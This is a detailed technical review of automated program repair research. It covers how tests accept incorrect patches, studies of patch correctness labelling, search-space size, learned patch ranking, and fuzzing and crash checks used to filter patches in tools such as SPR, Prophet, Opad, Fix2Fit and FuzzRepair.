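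The 2017 paper concludes that more tests remove wrong patches without producing more right ones. That is true of Nopol, but Angelix's results with the smaller sets contradict it. The extra tests apparently kept Angelix from stopping at a wrong patch before it reached a right one.

*An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* (2025), by Zemín, Godio and colleagues, extends the study and acknowledges a few additional correct repairs. The researchers also reran each failing input from Pex on the original patched program to check that the translation into C# had not caused the failure. They report that Pex found faults that held-out tests had missed in the patches, and that earlier work had underestimated overfitting in constraint-based tools.

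Results on other programs can be much better. In 2021, Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues used formal specifications and an automated verifier to check patches from seven Java repair tools, and found about 59% of them correct (*Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods*). Each faulty program was a verified program with exactly one bug added. A student's program can contain several bugs, and a patch for one will fail the specification if another remains, which may explain part of the gap.

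*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting has causes beyond weak tests. No procedure can decide for every program whether it meets its specification, so some overfitting is unavoidable when a tool has only tests to work from. This limits what any tool can guarantee, but it doesn't explain most of the failures here. For example, either of two tests the instructor had already written would have rejected GenProg's incorrect patch for the median program.

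## 2015 to 2018: Other languages, other tools and larger search spaces

The small programs in these studies were student homework, and many test scripts for the large ones checked only an exit code, which put repair tools at a disadvantage. Java projects commonly use JUnit, a framework whose tests compare actual results with expected ones. If poor test scripts were the main problem, the tools should do much better on well-tested Java code.

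Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, checked this with Defects4J, a public collection of 357 real bugs from five Java projects. They used 224 bugs from four of the projects, which together have 231,000 lines of code and 12,182 tests. (The fifth project runs its tests in a non-standard way.)

### 224 Java bugs

The researchers ran three tools they had built themselves. jGenProg and jKali are Java versions of GenProg and Kali. Nopol changes the condition of an `if` statement or puts a new condition in front of a statement. It uses the test runs to work out when the condition has to be true or false, and a solver then constructs an expression with those values. Each tool had three hours per bug and stopped at its first patch.

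| Tool | Bugs patched | Correct | Incorrect | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 |

Some bugs appear more than once in this table. Between them, the tools patched 47 of the 224 bugs (21%) and correctly repaired 9 (4%). Of the 84 patches, 13% were correct, or 27% if every unknown patch is counted as correct. So the problem extended beyond old C test scripts. Many wrong patches removed behaviour that no test checked. Others fitted the test data too closely. For example, if a failing test used a 2×2 matrix, the patch might work only for matrices of that size.

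jGenProg makes random choices, so its results could partly be luck. When Martinez and colleagues reran it ten times on each of the 27 bugs it had patched, it found a patch every time for 18 of them and in only a minority of runs for 3. Ten more runs on each of 5 unpatched bugs found nothing.

jGenProg also did something that GenProg had not managed on the C benchmark, where all its correct patches were deletions. In Math-70, a method for solving equations called `solve(min, max)` and left out the function to be solved. jGenProg replaced the call with `solve(f, min, max)`, which it copied from elsewhere in the same class, and the developers had made exactly the same change.

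When jKali makes the tests pass by removing code, the tests probably don't check what that code was for. In Math-8, a method fills an array with random values and crashes if a value has a type that the array can't hold. jKali deleted the line that stores the values, so the method returned an array of nulls. The failing test then passed because it checked only that the array had length 1.

Martinez and colleagues call a bug under-specified if its tests are this weak. They list 21 such bugs, which are all the bugs that jKali patched except Math-50, where deletion was the right fix. The list is slightly too long because it includes three bugs for which they could not tell whether jKali's patch was wrong. Despite its weak tests, one of the 21 bugs, Chart-5, received a correct patch from Nopol that was similar to the developers' own.

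A patch counted as correct if it was identical or equivalent to the developers' fix. One researcher, the analyst, studied each patch for a few minutes to several hours, then presented the verdict to a colleague. If they had doubts or disagreed, they labelled the patch "unknown". The work took more than ten full days. The first version of the study, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (Martinez, Durieux and colleagues, 2015), reported the same counts but mentioned only the analyst. In neither version did a second person label the patches independently, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The ratings are also not entirely consistent. The researchers rated eight patches as "expert", meaning impossible for them to validate, yet labelled four of them incorrect.

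### Correct patches outside GenProg's reach

When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with stronger tests, it found no further correct patches. Either its search space contained none, or its search missed them. Evidence on this came from Long and Rinard's tool SPR, which can make several changes that GenProg can't:

- It narrows or widens the condition of an `if` statement, turning `C` into `C && P` or `C || P`.
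- It makes a statement run only if a new condition P is true.
- It inserts a jump, such as `return` or `break`, that happens only if P is true.
- It replaces a variable, constant or function call inside a statement, or copies a statement and changes the copy in this way.
- It inserts code that initialises memory.

The condition P compares a variable E with a constant K, as in `E == K` or `E != K`, where K is a value that E had during a failing test. SPR first leaves P blank and checks whether any sequence of true and false values for P would make the tests pass. If none would, it does not try any specific conditions for P.

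In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) looked for correct patches in SPR's search space. They used 69 of the 105 benchmark defects, excluding the 36 that were deliberate changes of behaviour. SPR's normal search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69. GenProg and RSRepair had each correctly repaired one of the 69, and AE had repaired two. SPR's correct patches for the remaining defects were outside the search spaces of all three tools.

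This suggests that GenProg could not have produced a correct patch for most of these defects, however long it searched. It isn't proof, since GenProg's search space might contain a correct patch in some other form. But studies of version histories also suggest that copying existing code usually isn't enough. Long and Rinard cite one study in which existing code was enough to construct 10% of developers' changes, and another in which the figure was between 3% and 17%.

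### What happened when the search space grew

SPR's search space held no correct patch for the other 50 defects, so Long and Rinard enlarged it in three ways. SPR normally tries to change the 200 statements that fault localisation ranks highest, and they raised this limit to 300 and then 2,000 (they also tried 100). They let P use `<` and `>` and compare two variables. They also let SPR replace a variable or constant with a short expression, such as the sum of two variables.

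For example, in the cash machine function `withdraw`, SPR's normal space only allows P to compare `amount` or `balance` with 50, the value both variables had in the failing test. SPR can use `&&` to add `balance != 50` or `amount != 50` to the faulty condition. Both patches pass the three tests but are incorrect.

With the richer conditions, SPR can also add `amount != balance` or `amount > balance`, which are correct repairs. But five more wrong conditions also pass the tests: `balance < 50`, `balance > 50`, `amount < 50`, `amount > 50` and `amount < balance`. Counting only conditions added with `&&`, the search space grows from two plausible patches, both wrong, to nine, two of them correct. SPR produces a correct repair only if it tries one before any of the seven wrong patches.

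Long and Rinard measured the effect on real defects with SPR and with Prophet, a later tool that searches the same space in a different order. They ran each tool for up to 12 hours per defect and recorded every plausible patch it found. The table gives Prophet's results, with Long and Rinard's separate figures for php and the other programs added together. Columns 3 to 5 divide the defects in column 2.

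| Search space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | No patch in 12 hours | All plausible patches found | All correct patches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 2,760 | 20 |
| 200 statements (normal) | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 2,849 | 25 |
| 200, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 11,415 | 19 |
| 300 statements | 19 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 2,835 | 25 |
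| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 1,346 | 17 |
| 2,000, richer conditions and replacements | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 8,102 | 11 |

The largest search space contained correct patches for five more defects than the normal one, but Prophet found a correct patch first for only 6 defects, compared with 15 in the normal space. SPR did so for 7 defects, compared with 11. Neither tool did better in any of the larger spaces than in the normal one.

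One reason for this is that a larger space contains more wrong patches that pass the tests and block the correct one. For Prophet, the richer conditions alone quadrupled the number of plausible patches without adding a correct patch for any more defects. The other reason is that a larger space takes longer to search. The largest space contained several hundred thousand candidates per defect on average, and for seven defects Prophet found no plausible patch in 12 hours. Plausible wrong patches also take longer to test than other wrong patches, because the tool has to run them on the whole test suite instead of dropping them at the first failed test.

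Even in the normal space, Prophet found 114 plausible patches for every correct one. The ratio depended heavily on the program. For php, Prophet found 285 plausible patches, of which 18 were correct, or about 16 to 1. For the other programs it found 2,564, of which 7 were correct, or about 366 to 1.

Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the next largest suite has 773. For each of five php defects, only one of the patches Prophet tried passed the tests, and that patch was correct. Their explanation is plausible, but php is only one program and may differ from the others in other ways. Even strong tests can accept incorrect patches. For one php defect, Prophet found 92 plausible patches, only one of which was correct.

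### How ranking changes the odds

If a defect has n plausible patches, of which c are correct, and the tool tries them in random order, the chance that the first patch it accepts is correct is

c / n.

For one defect in libtiff, Prophet found 328 plausible patches, of which one was correct. In random order, the correct patch would have a 0.3% chance of coming first, and a developer would have to read 164.5 patches on average to find it. Prophet tried the correct patch before the other 327, so it accepted that one first.

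SPR orders its candidate patches by handwritten rules. For example, it first tries patches that only change the condition of an `if` statement, and later tries those that insert most kinds of new statement. Long and Rinard explain in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code* that Prophet instead learns its order from patches that human developers wrote for open-source projects. The aim is to learn what correct patches have in common across different programs.

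Prophet describes each patch by a list of features. Some record what kind of change the patch makes and what kind of code surrounds it. Others record how the program already uses the values that appear in the patch. An invented example is "the patch checks a pointer that the next statement uses". Long and Rinard (2015), in *Prophet*, combine these features with fault localisation in a probability model. In outline, the probability that a patch is correct is proportional to

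L × exp(θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … ),

where L depends on how suspicious the changed statement is, each f is 1 if the patch has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each θ is a learned weight. If the pointer feature had a weight of 2, a patch with this feature would score e², or about 7.4 times, as high as an otherwise identical patch without it. In training, Prophet chooses the weights that make the human patches as probable as possible. It then tests its own candidates in order of probability. The tests still decide which patches pass, and the model only decides which ones the tool tries first.

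Prophet's first accepted patch was correct for 15 of the 69 defects, while SPR's was correct for 11. The table compares Prophet's patch order with a random order for six defects.

| Defect | Plausible patches | Correct | Chance of a correct patch first, random order | Position of the first correct patch in Prophet's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libtiff, revision d13be7 | 1,703 | 1 | 0.06% | 1 |
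| libtiff, revision ee2ce5 | 328 | 1 | 0.3% | 1 |
| fbc, revision 5458 | 47 | 2 | 4% | 1 |
| php, revision 309892 | 26 | 4 | 15% | 1 |
| php, revision 310011 | 69 | 1 | 1.4% | 21 |
| php, revision 309688 | 92 | 1 | 1.1% | 83 |

Adding up c/n over all the defects gives the average number of defects that random order would repair correctly. For the plausible patches that Prophet found in its normal space, the sum is about 7.3, so ranking roughly doubled the number of correct repairs. In php, random order would repair 6.5 defects correctly and Prophet repaired 10. Ranking helped more in the other programs, which had the weakest tests: random order would repair 0.8 defects correctly and Prophet repaired 5.

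The ranking can also be badly wrong. In the last row of the table, a developer reading patches in Prophet's order would go through 82 wrong ones before reaching a correct one, far more than in a random order. Nothing about a single accepted patch shows whether the ranking worked in that case. Over the whole benchmark, Prophet's first patch was wrong for at least 7 defects, 4 with a correct patch in the search space and 3 without.

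Long and Rinard also estimated what a developer would gain by reading up to ten patches per defect. In Prophet's order, the developer would read 84 patches and find correct ones for 16 defects, compared with about 126 patches and 12 or 13 defects if the same patches were in random order.

ClearView used a different kind of extra information: conditions it had learned from normal runs. Its first candidate worked for five of the nine Firefox vulnerabilities it patched, and it needed two or three attempts for three more. But it dealt with a narrow class of faults, and its patches only had to keep Firefox running.

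### Who decides that a patch is correct

In most of these studies, the people who judged the patches had also built some of the tools. For example, the same group built SPR and Prophet and counted their correct patches. Long and Rinard say that correct and incorrect patches were easy to tell apart for these defects, because every correct patch was small and matched the developers' own. Other patches are harder to judge, such as Nopol's fix for a Java stopwatch that overwrote its stop time if a user suspended it and then stopped it. The developers added the check `runningState == STATE_RUNNING`, while Nopol added `stopTime < STATE_RUNNING`. Nopol's check looks like nonsense but is equivalent, because the stop time is −1 while the watch runs and a large number once it is suspended.

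Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, tested how far judgements of patch correctness can be trusted. They asked 35 professional developers to label 189 patches from eight tools. The tools' builders had already labelled all of these patches. Five developers compared each patch with the human fix and said whether the two were equivalent. All five gave the same definite answer for 118 patches, and a majority agreed on 187, calling 152 incorrect and 35 correct.

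The builders' labels matched the majority for 166 of the 187 patches, or 88.8%. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, because most of the patches are plainly wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₒ is 0.888 and pₑ is about 0.63, so κ is about 0.70, which researchers usually describe as substantial. For the 118 unanimous patches, the agreement was 89.0% and κ was 0.72.

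These figures suggest that the builders' labels were generally reliable, but less so when they called a patch correct. The builders had called 43 of the 187 patches correct, and the developers rejected 10 of them, almost a quarter. The developers accepted only 2 patches that the builders had called incorrect. The 10 rejections matter more than the overall agreement suggests, because a tool's reputation depends on its correct patches.

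The developers could be wrong too. Each judged 27 patches in at most an hour, about two minutes per patch, while the Defects4J researchers had spent roughly an hour per patch. When Le and colleagues asked some developers who had disagreed with the majority to look again, 5 of the 8 who replied changed their answers. One of the three sets of builders' labels was Le's own, so the study was not fully independent of the people it assessed.

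Tests can avoid this subjectivity, but they miss many incorrect patches. Le and colleagues used two automatic test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, to look for tests on which a patch behaved differently from the human fix. DiffTGen exposed 27 of the 152 incorrect patches and Randoop exposed 31. Together they exposed 51, about a third. If a study had treated every patch that survived both tools as correct, its labels would have agreed with the developers' labels only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.15). This is direct evidence that an overfitting rate measured with held-out tests can be far below the true rate of incorrect patches, at least in large programs.

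The generated tests did catch some patches that people had missed. Three had been labeled "unknown", and one, jGenProg's patch for Math-73, had been labeled "correct". It was among the 11 patches the Defects4J study had counted as correct. The developers also rejected one of the five Nopol patches that study had counted as correct. Le and colleagues recommend running the test generators first and judging the remaining patches by hand, and they urge researchers to publish their patches so that others can check the labels.

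All of these labels use the developers' fix as the standard, which Le Goues and colleagues consider probably too strict. They add that experienced developers fix the same bug in different ways, and that the right standard depends on how the patch will be used. A patch that a system installs automatically may need to meet different requirements from one that only gives a programmer an idea.

Whether they are right depends on what "matching" means. If it meant the same text, the standard would certainly be too strict. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, examined 177 correct patches for Defects4J and found that 45 of them (25.4%) differed in their code from the developers' fix. But most researchers accept any patch that behaves in the same way, and all 45 did. (Wang and colleagues had started with 185 patches that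 the tools' builders called correct and discarded 8 as wrong. This is a much lower error rate than Le and colleagues found, but the patches came from different tools, and the judges of most of them were undergraduates.)

The main disagreement is about patches that behave differently from the developers' fix but still acceptably, such as GenProg's openldap patch, which limits the server to 127 tags. Wang and colleagues' study can't show how common these are, because it included only equivalent patches. The Defects4J labels don't clearly cover them either, because a "correct" patch has to be equivalent to the developers' fix and an "incorrect" one has to leave the bug or break expected behaviour. Some of the 12 patches labelled "unknown", and perhaps a few of the 61 labelled "incorrect", might count as acceptable under a looser standard.

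A looser standard would change the results of the 2015 audit of GenProg, RSRepair and AE much less, because Qi and colleagues had a failing test for every plausible patch they called incorrect. Anyone who counted such a patch as a repair would have to argue that the failure doesn't matter to the program's users.

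## 2009 to 2023: Generated inputs and crash checks as filters

Researchers who exposed incorrect patches usually had a source of correct answers, such as an instructor's solution, a formal specification or the developers' own fix. A repair tool working on a new bug has none of these. It can generate thousands of new inputs for the program, but it has no way to determine what the program should do with them. This is known as the oracle problem, and it limits how far a tool can strengthen its own validation suite.

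When the correct output for a generated input is unknown, tools commonly either assume that whatever the unpatched program does is right or ignore the output and check only that the patched program doesn't crash or misuse memory.

### The faulty program as its own oracle

EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, searches for inputs that cover as much of the code as possible and records what the program does with each one as the expected result. If the program is faulty, some of these tests record the bug as correct behaviour, and a repair tool that requires patches to pass all of them can only accept wrong patches.

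Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, tried two ways to use such tests without requiring a patch to pass all of them. They used the 224 Java bugs that Martinez and colleagues had used. The first method, MinImpact, works with jGenProg. It spends a limited time collecting every patch that passes the developers' tests, generates new tests for the files that each patch changes, and returns the patch that fails the fewest, on the idea that a correct patch should change little of the program's behaviour apart from the bug.

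The second, UnsatGuided, works with Nopol, which turns tests into a constraint for a solver. UnsatGuided drops a generated test if its constraint contradicts the one from the developers' tests. In the earlier notation, it drops a test t if A(T ∪ {t}) is empty.

A larger search space makes wrong tests harder for UnsatGuided to detect, as the cash machine function `withdraw` shows. The failing test requires the condition on line 2 to be false for (50, 50). A test recorded from `withdraw(60, 60)` wrongly requires it to be true for (60, 60). If the tool can only compare `amount` with `balance`, no condition satisfies both tests, so UnsatGuided drops the recorded one. If the tool can also write `balance != 50`, one condition satisfies both tests, so UnsatGuided keeps the wrong test, which rules out the correct patch.

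In the 2017 experiments, generated tests often changed which patch a tool returned but had little effect on whether that patch was correct. In a revised version of the study (2018), Yu and colleagues found that UnsatGuided reduced newly introduced regressions for 16 of 19 bugs but did very little about incomplete fixes.

This difference arises because the recorded outputs are right only on inputs that the faulty program handles correctly. On those inputs, a recorded test protects existing behaviour. For example, a test recording that `withdraw(20, 50)` returns 20 rejects the deletion patch. On inputs that trigger the bug, the recorded output is wrong. Dropping the test leaves the tool unable to check whether a patch fixes that input, and keeping it is worse, because the tool then rejects patches that do fix it.

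The two sets of results are compatible, because a patch that breaks less existing behaviour can still leave part of the bug in place.

### What a crash check catches

The other approach needs no expected outputs, because almost no program should crash or corrupt its memory on any input. Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury (2019), in *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair*, give an example from FFmpeg, a collection of audio and video software. At one point in decoding an image, FFmpeg needs room for at least `width + 4` more bytes in a buffer. It checks for this, but with the wrong number:

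```
if (remaining_space < width + 3)
    return AVERROR_INVALIDDATA;
```

If exactly `width + 3` bytes remain, the check lets the data through and FFmpeg writes past the end of the buffer. The developers changed the 3 to a 4. The table compares their fix with three wrong patches. The last is an invented extreme that always returns the error, effectively deleting this part of the decoder.

| Condition for rejecting the data | `width + 2` bytes left | `width + 3` bytes left (crash reproducer) | `width + 4` bytes left |
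|---|---|---|---|
| `remaining_space < width + 3` (unpatched) | rejects | overflows | decodes |
| `remaining_space < width + 4` (correct) | rejects | rejects | decodes |
| `remaining_space >= width + 3` | overflows | rejects | rejects valid data |
| `remaining_space < width + 5` | rejects | rejects | rejects valid data |
| `true` | rejects | rejects | rejects valid data |

All four patches stop the overflow on the crash reproducer. If a fuzzer then finds an input that leaves `width + 2` bytes, a crash check discards the patch with `>=`. No input will make it discard the last two, because returning an error doesn't cause a crash. A patch that deletes a feature usually has fewer ways to crash than the original program, because code that doesn't run can't overflow a buffer.

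A crash check might, however, catch a patch that deletes a safeguard. For example, the patches that removed libtiff's check for integer overflow left the risky code running without protection.

### Opad: rejecting patches that make the program worse

In *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (2017), Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues built a filter called Opad and tried it on patches from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR. They used the 45 bugs in the GenProg benchmark for which at least one of these tools had produced a patch.

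Opad starts with the inputs from the developers' tests, leaving out any that crash the program. It passes them to AFL, a widely used fuzzer, which randomly changes an input and keeps the result if it makes the program follow a new execution path. AFL then mutates the inputs it has kept. Yang and colleagues stopped AFL once it had gone two hours without finding a new path. This produced between 452 and 31,904 new inputs per bug.

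Opad runs both the unpatched and the patched program on each input and checks for crashes, repeating each run ten times in case the result varies. It also runs both versions under Valgrind, which counts leaked bytes and reports memory errors, such as the use of uninitialised or already freed memory. Valgrind can also detect these errors when the program runs the developers' existing tests, even if the output is right.

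Finally, Opad counts the inputs on which the patch made things worse:

O = number of inputs that the unpatched program passes and the patched program fails.

It rejects the patch if O is greater than zero. With Valgrind, an input counts toward O if the patched program has extra memory errors or leaks more bytes than the unpatched program.

The simpler rule of rejecting every patch that crashes on some input can also reject correct patches, because large programs contain other bugs that the patch was not meant to fix. For 53% of the bugs, the correct patch still failed on some input that the unpatched program also failed on.

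Because of this rule, Opad can't detect an incomplete fix when the program crashes both before and after the patch. Yang and colleagues found that this limitation mattered little on their benchmark. For 92% of the incorrect patches, any input that failed both before and after the patch also failed with the correct patch, so counting it would not have helped. But most of these bugs produced wrong output rather than crashes. The limitation could matter more for bugs that crash the program, because after an incomplete fix, a similar input often still crashes it.

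Opad rejected 321 of the 427 incorrect patches, or 75%. More than half of the 427 were SPR patches for a single libtiff bug:

| Source of the incorrect patches | Patches | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg and AE | 120 | 49 (41%) |
| Kali | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| SPR, one libtiff bug | 238 | 238 (100%) |
| SPR, all other bugs | 52 | 27 (52%) |
| Total | 427 | 321 (75%) |

Without those 238 patches, the rate is 44%. They are also weak evidence that Opad can recognise a wrong patch, because Opad also rejected the correct patch for the same bug. The unpatched program stopped before it reached an obsolete assertion. The correct patch let the program continue, and the assertion then failed on some of the new inputs. Some of the 238 wrong patches may have failed for the same reason.

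The other results fit the distinction between features and safeguards. Opad rejected only 2 of the 35 incorrect GenProg and AE patches for lighttpd, a web server in which Qi and colleagues had found deleted features. For the bug where the tools removed libtiff's overflow check, Opad rejected SPR's patch and five of the six from GenProg and AE, but not Kali's.

Valgrind was about as useful as the fuzzer. Outside the 238 patches, crashes on fuzzed inputs exposed fewer than 40 wrong patches, while running Valgrind on the developers' own tests exposed 42. This is unsurprising because the tools' patches often removed initialisation or the code that frees memory, and Valgrind checks for the resulting faults.

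A filter can also help a tool find a correct patch by removing wrong ones that the tool would try first. In another libtiff bug, a condition tested for more than one strip of image data when it should have tested for more than two. SPR added `&& 0` to the condition, so the branch never ran, even for the malformed images it was meant to handle. Opad rejected this patch and 12 others, and SPR then reached the correct one.

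Yang and colleagues report that Opad raised the number of bugs SPR repaired correctly from 11 to 12, but their detailed results show this gain only with the crash check alone. When Valgrind also ran on the fuzzed inputs, Opad rejected correct patches for two php bugs, because the patched programs ran further and exposed other faults. With every check on, SPR correctly repaired 10 bugs, one fewer than without Opad.

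Opad could not have helped GenProg, AE or Kali in this way, because their search spaces held no further correct patches for these bugs.

Yang and colleagues also examined the generated inputs by hand to see how many might have exposed a wrong patch if the correct output had been known. The highest share they found for any bug was almost 40% (2,310 of 5,967 inputs). For bugs like this one, the fuzzer had already found useful inputs, but Opad lacked the correct outputs.

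### Fix2Fit: searching for inputs that separate patches

AFL looks for inputs that reach new code, but inputs that reach no new code can also be useful for repair. In the FFmpeg example, inputs that leave `width + 2` and `width + 4` bytes reach the same check, but the patches differ in how they handle them. Gao and colleagues' tool, Fix2Fit, looks for inputs like these.

Fix2Fit makes one-line patches. It can change the right-hand side of an assignment or the condition of an `if` statement, or make a statement depend on a new condition. For the FFmpeg bug, it found 1,807 patches that stopped the original crash. Running each one on every new input would take far too long, so Fix2Fit sorts them into groups.

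Two patches belong to the same group if their new expressions have had the same values in every test so far. On the crash reproducer, for example, `remaining_space < width + 4` and `remaining_space < width + 5` are both true, so these two patches start in the same group. Fix2Fit can compute the values for all the patches in a single run by replacing the expression in the program with a call to a procedure that evaluates every candidate. The procedure returns one of the values, and the program continues with it.

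The search then repeats these steps:

1. Fix2Fit picks an input and mutates it, favouring inputs that come close to the patched line.
2. If the new input reaches that line, Fix2Fit splits any group whose patches now have different values.
3. It discards the groups whose patches crash on the input.
4. It keeps the input for further mutation if it reached new code or split at least one group.

An input with `width + 4` bytes left separates the two FFmpeg patches above, because it makes the first patch's condition false and the second's true. The program doesn't crash with either patch, so Fix2Fit keeps both but puts them in different groups.

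Fix2Fit scores each new input t by its separability:

separability(t) = b(t) / (largest b of any input generated so far),

where b(t) is the number of groups that t splits. Inputs with a high score get more mutations. If s is the separability, c is the time since the search began and M is a maximum that the user sets, Fix2Fit multiplies the usual number of mutations by

M^(s × (1 − 20^(−c/x))),

where x was four hours in the experiments. At the start, the exponent is zero and separability makes no difference, so the fuzzer explores broadly. After four hours the exponent is 0.95 × s, and the fuzzer concentrates on inputs that separate patches.

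Gao and colleagues favour inputs that separate patches over inputs that crash many patches. They argue that a crash often depends on one exact value, such as a zero in a division, so inputs close to a crashing one usually don't crash, while differences between patches change more gradually from one input to the next. When they compared the two scores on six projects, separability removed more patches on five and the same share on the sixth, but the gain was never more than 5 percentage points.

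Fix2Fit also handles a case that Opad's rule misses, in which the patched program crashes on an input that also crashed the original. Fix2Fit compares the stack trace (the list of functions that were running at the time of the crash) with that of the bug it is trying to fix. If the crash comes from the same defect, the patch counts as wrong, so the check can catch incomplete fixes.

Fix2Fit checks for crashes with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, the latter of which catches faults such as signed integer overflow and misaligned pointers. The sanitizers matter because 49 of the 81 defects in the experiment were integer or buffer overflows, which often cause damage without stopping the program. They may also catch a patch that only moves an overflow somewhere less obvious. They don't detect a patch that rejects valid data, because it causes none of these faults.

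The 81 defects came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each project had only 3 to 23 developer tests. The table shows the results after 24 hours of fuzzing.

| Project | Defects | Plausible patches removed | Average number of groups left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj.4 (map projections) | 10 | 71% | 4.8 |
| Libarchive (archive files) | 12 | 28% | 74.4 |
| FFmpeg | 26 | 61% | 98.9 |
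| Openjpeg (JPEG 2000 images) | 12 | 56% | 47.3 |
| Libssh (secure connections) | 8 | 51% | 28.3 |
| Libchewing (phonetic text input) | 13 | 95% | 1.3 |

These are shares of all plausible patches, while Opad's 75% is a share of the incorrect ones. Since correct patches are usually rare among plausible ones, the share of incorrect patches removed is probably similar. This can't be confirmed from the study because Gao and colleagues did not determine which patches were correct.

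Fix2Fit's guidance helped somewhat. On FFmpeg, Fix2Fit removed 61% of the plausible patches, while AFL alone removed 52%. Gao and colleagues also tested the remaining patches on all the inputs from Fix2Fit, AFL and AFLGo, a version of AFL that directs inputs toward chosen lines of code. On average, 96.3% of the patches Fix2Fit kept never crashed, compared with 85.4% of those AFL kept. The true shares are probably lower, since no fuzzer tries every input.

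A patch that never crashes can still be wrong, so Gao and colleagues estimated what would happen if a developer supplied the correct output for a few well-chosen inputs. With five to ten answers, they expected the total reduction to reach 93%. This rough estimate involved no actual developers and assumed that each answer would leave only one part of a split group, with every part equally likely to be the right one. It still supports Yang and colleagues' finding that known outputs help more than additional inputs. Grouping also lets developers review one patch from each group instead of hundreds of similar ones.

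### Fuzzing patches and inputs together

Opad and Fix2Fit remove patches from a set that a repair tool has already generated. In their 2022 survey, Gao and colleagues describe fuzzing and repair as random searches, one over inputs and the other over program changes, and suggest that each could help the other. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (Zhang, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2023) presents FuzzRepair, a tool built on this idea. Evolving programs and tests together was first proposed in 2008, but that method needed a formal specification.

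FuzzRepair uses one modified copy of AFL to mutate patches and another to mutate inputs. The patch fuzzer starts from the program's original statements and makes small changes, such as replacing an operator or a variable. For example, three changes turn `(lo + hi) / 2`, which can overflow, into `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, which can't overflow if `lo` and `hi` are valid array indices. The fuzzer keeps a patch for further mutation if it is plausible, passes another failing test, or makes the program take new branches.

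Once there are enough plausible patches, the input fuzzer looks for inputs that make some of them fail. FuzzRepair discards the failing patches and adds these inputs to the validation suite, so the patch fuzzer can't produce the same mistakes again. The two fuzzers alternate until time runs out. This lets FuzzRepair replace the patches it discards, whereas Fix2Fit can only shrink its original set.

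This is practical only if testing a patch is fast, and recompiling a large C program can take minutes. FuzzRepair therefore never recompiles. It puts a trap instruction at the patched line of the compiled program. When the program reaches the trap, an interpreter executes the new statement and returns control to the program. FuzzRepair tested about 240 patches per second on average, while Darjeeling, a newer tool based on GenProg, tested six per minute on the same benchmark.

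Zhang and colleagues compared six tools on VulnLoc, a set of 43 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, each with a single input that triggers it. Every tool had one hour per vulnerability.

| Tool | Method | Vulnerabilities with a plausible patch |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzRepair | fuzzes patches and inputs | 41 |
| CPR | analyses many patches at once with a constraint solver | 35 |
| Fix2Fit | groups patches and fuzzes inputs | 33 |
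| Darjeeling | mutates statements | 14 |
| Senx | applies safety rules for particular kinds of vulnerability | 13 |
| Prophet | ranks patches with a learned model | 11 |

The two vulnerabilities that FuzzRepair missed were in FFmpeg, and the researchers could not reproduce them for any of the tools. (Fix2Fit's total may be a mistake, since its results for the individual programs add up to 36.)

The table compares how quickly the tools find a patch that passes. It is little evidence of how good their patches are, because Zhang and colleagues did not count correct patches. The one-hour limit puts tools that recompile at a disadvantage, but it is realistic, since 72% of developers in a survey they cite did not want to wait more than 30 minutes. CPR had an advantage because someone has to tell it where to make the change.

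FuzzRepair's second check is more informative about patch quality. After the crash check, it compares the patched program with the original on inputs that don't crash the original, and treats any difference in behaviour as a sign that the patch is wrong. EvoSuite's recorded tests use the same principle, but it is safer for a vulnerability, because many of the inputs that the original program handles incorrectly make it crash, so the comparison leaves them out. In the FFmpeg example, the original program correctly decodes data that leaves `width + 4` bytes, so this comparison would reject the patch with `width + 5` and the one that deletes the feature.

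Across all 41 vulnerabilities, the crash check rejected about 32,000 patches, and the comparison with the original rejected another 92,000 that had passed the crash check. Most of the 92,000 were for four bugs in coreutils, a set of basic command-line tools. The crash check rejected none of the patches for these bugs. Excluding coreutils, the comparison rejected about 22,000. The crash check rejected no patches for seven of the vulnerabilities, and the comparison rejected some for six of those seven.

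Some rejected patches may be correct, because an input can trigger the bug without crashing the program, and a correct patch should then behave differently from the original. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can be inaccurate and that wrong patches can still pass it. They see FuzzRepair as an aid to developers, partly because it also ranks the places where a fix might go. The place where developers made their fix was in its top five for 17 vulnerabilities and its top ten for 25.

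### ClearView and survival as the aim

Opad, Fix2Fit and FuzzRepair use crashes as a substitute for a missing correctness check. ClearView, built in 2009, was instead designed to avoid the failure itself, so that a program under attack would keep running. A patch could achieve this without producing a sensible result for the attacker's input.

ClearView has no validation suite. Its patches act only when an attack breaks an invariant that ClearView learned from normal runs. For example, if an index always stayed between 0 and 15 in normal runs and an attack sets it to 5,000, the patch might force the index back into that range or make the function return early. If the program survives the next attack, ClearView keeps the patch. Otherwise, it tries another.

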